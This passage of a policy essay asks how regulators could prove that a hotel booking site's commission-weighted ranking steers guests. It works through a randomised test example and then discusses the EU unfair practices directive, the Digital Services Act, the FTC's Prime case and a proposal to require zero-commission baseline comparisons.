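Suppose a hotel site randomly gives 10,000 guests a ranking that takes commission into account and another 10,000 a ranking that doesn't. In the first group 2,400 people book hotel B, and in the second 2,000 do. If the commission ranking deterred nobody from booking hotel B, it led about 400 people to book it. That is good evidence of steering, but nobody can tell which of the 2,400 were steered.

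A guest who sues over the booking has about a one-in-six chance of being one of those 400 people. If the worse room was worth 4 euros less to each of them, the claim is worth about 67 cents on average. A regulator is in a better position because it can rely on the total effect, and the EU directive requires it to show only that a practice is likely to distort decisions.

But it first has to get the figures, which an outsider can't produce. The Digital Services Act lets the Commission require very large platforms to explain how they designed and tested their recommenders. *Online advertising at the crossroads of different regulatory frameworks* (2026), a European Commission study of the advertising market, nevertheless concludes that the act has not yet made clear whether large platforms' measures against harm from their advertising systems work.

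Internal documents can help prove unfair influence. In the Prime case, the FTC quoted Amazon employees who had called unwanted subscriptions "an unspoken cancer". Such comments existed because people had designed the sign-up pages. If a system learns on its own to promote high-margin hotels to careless guests, there may be no such comments, only a test showing that the new version earned more. Firms would also have a reason not to investigate further if the findings could later be used against them.

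The law could make the firm produce the evidence. Under the 2005 directive, authorities can already require a trader to substantiate factual claims, and "recommended for you" is arguably such a claim. A stronger rule could require large sites to regularly compare their rankings with those produced when the commission weight is set to zero, and to keep the results for regulators. The site would still have to decide what serves a guest best, and could choose a measure that makes its ranking look good. But the regulator could challenge that choice, which is easier than reconstructing the ranking from outside.
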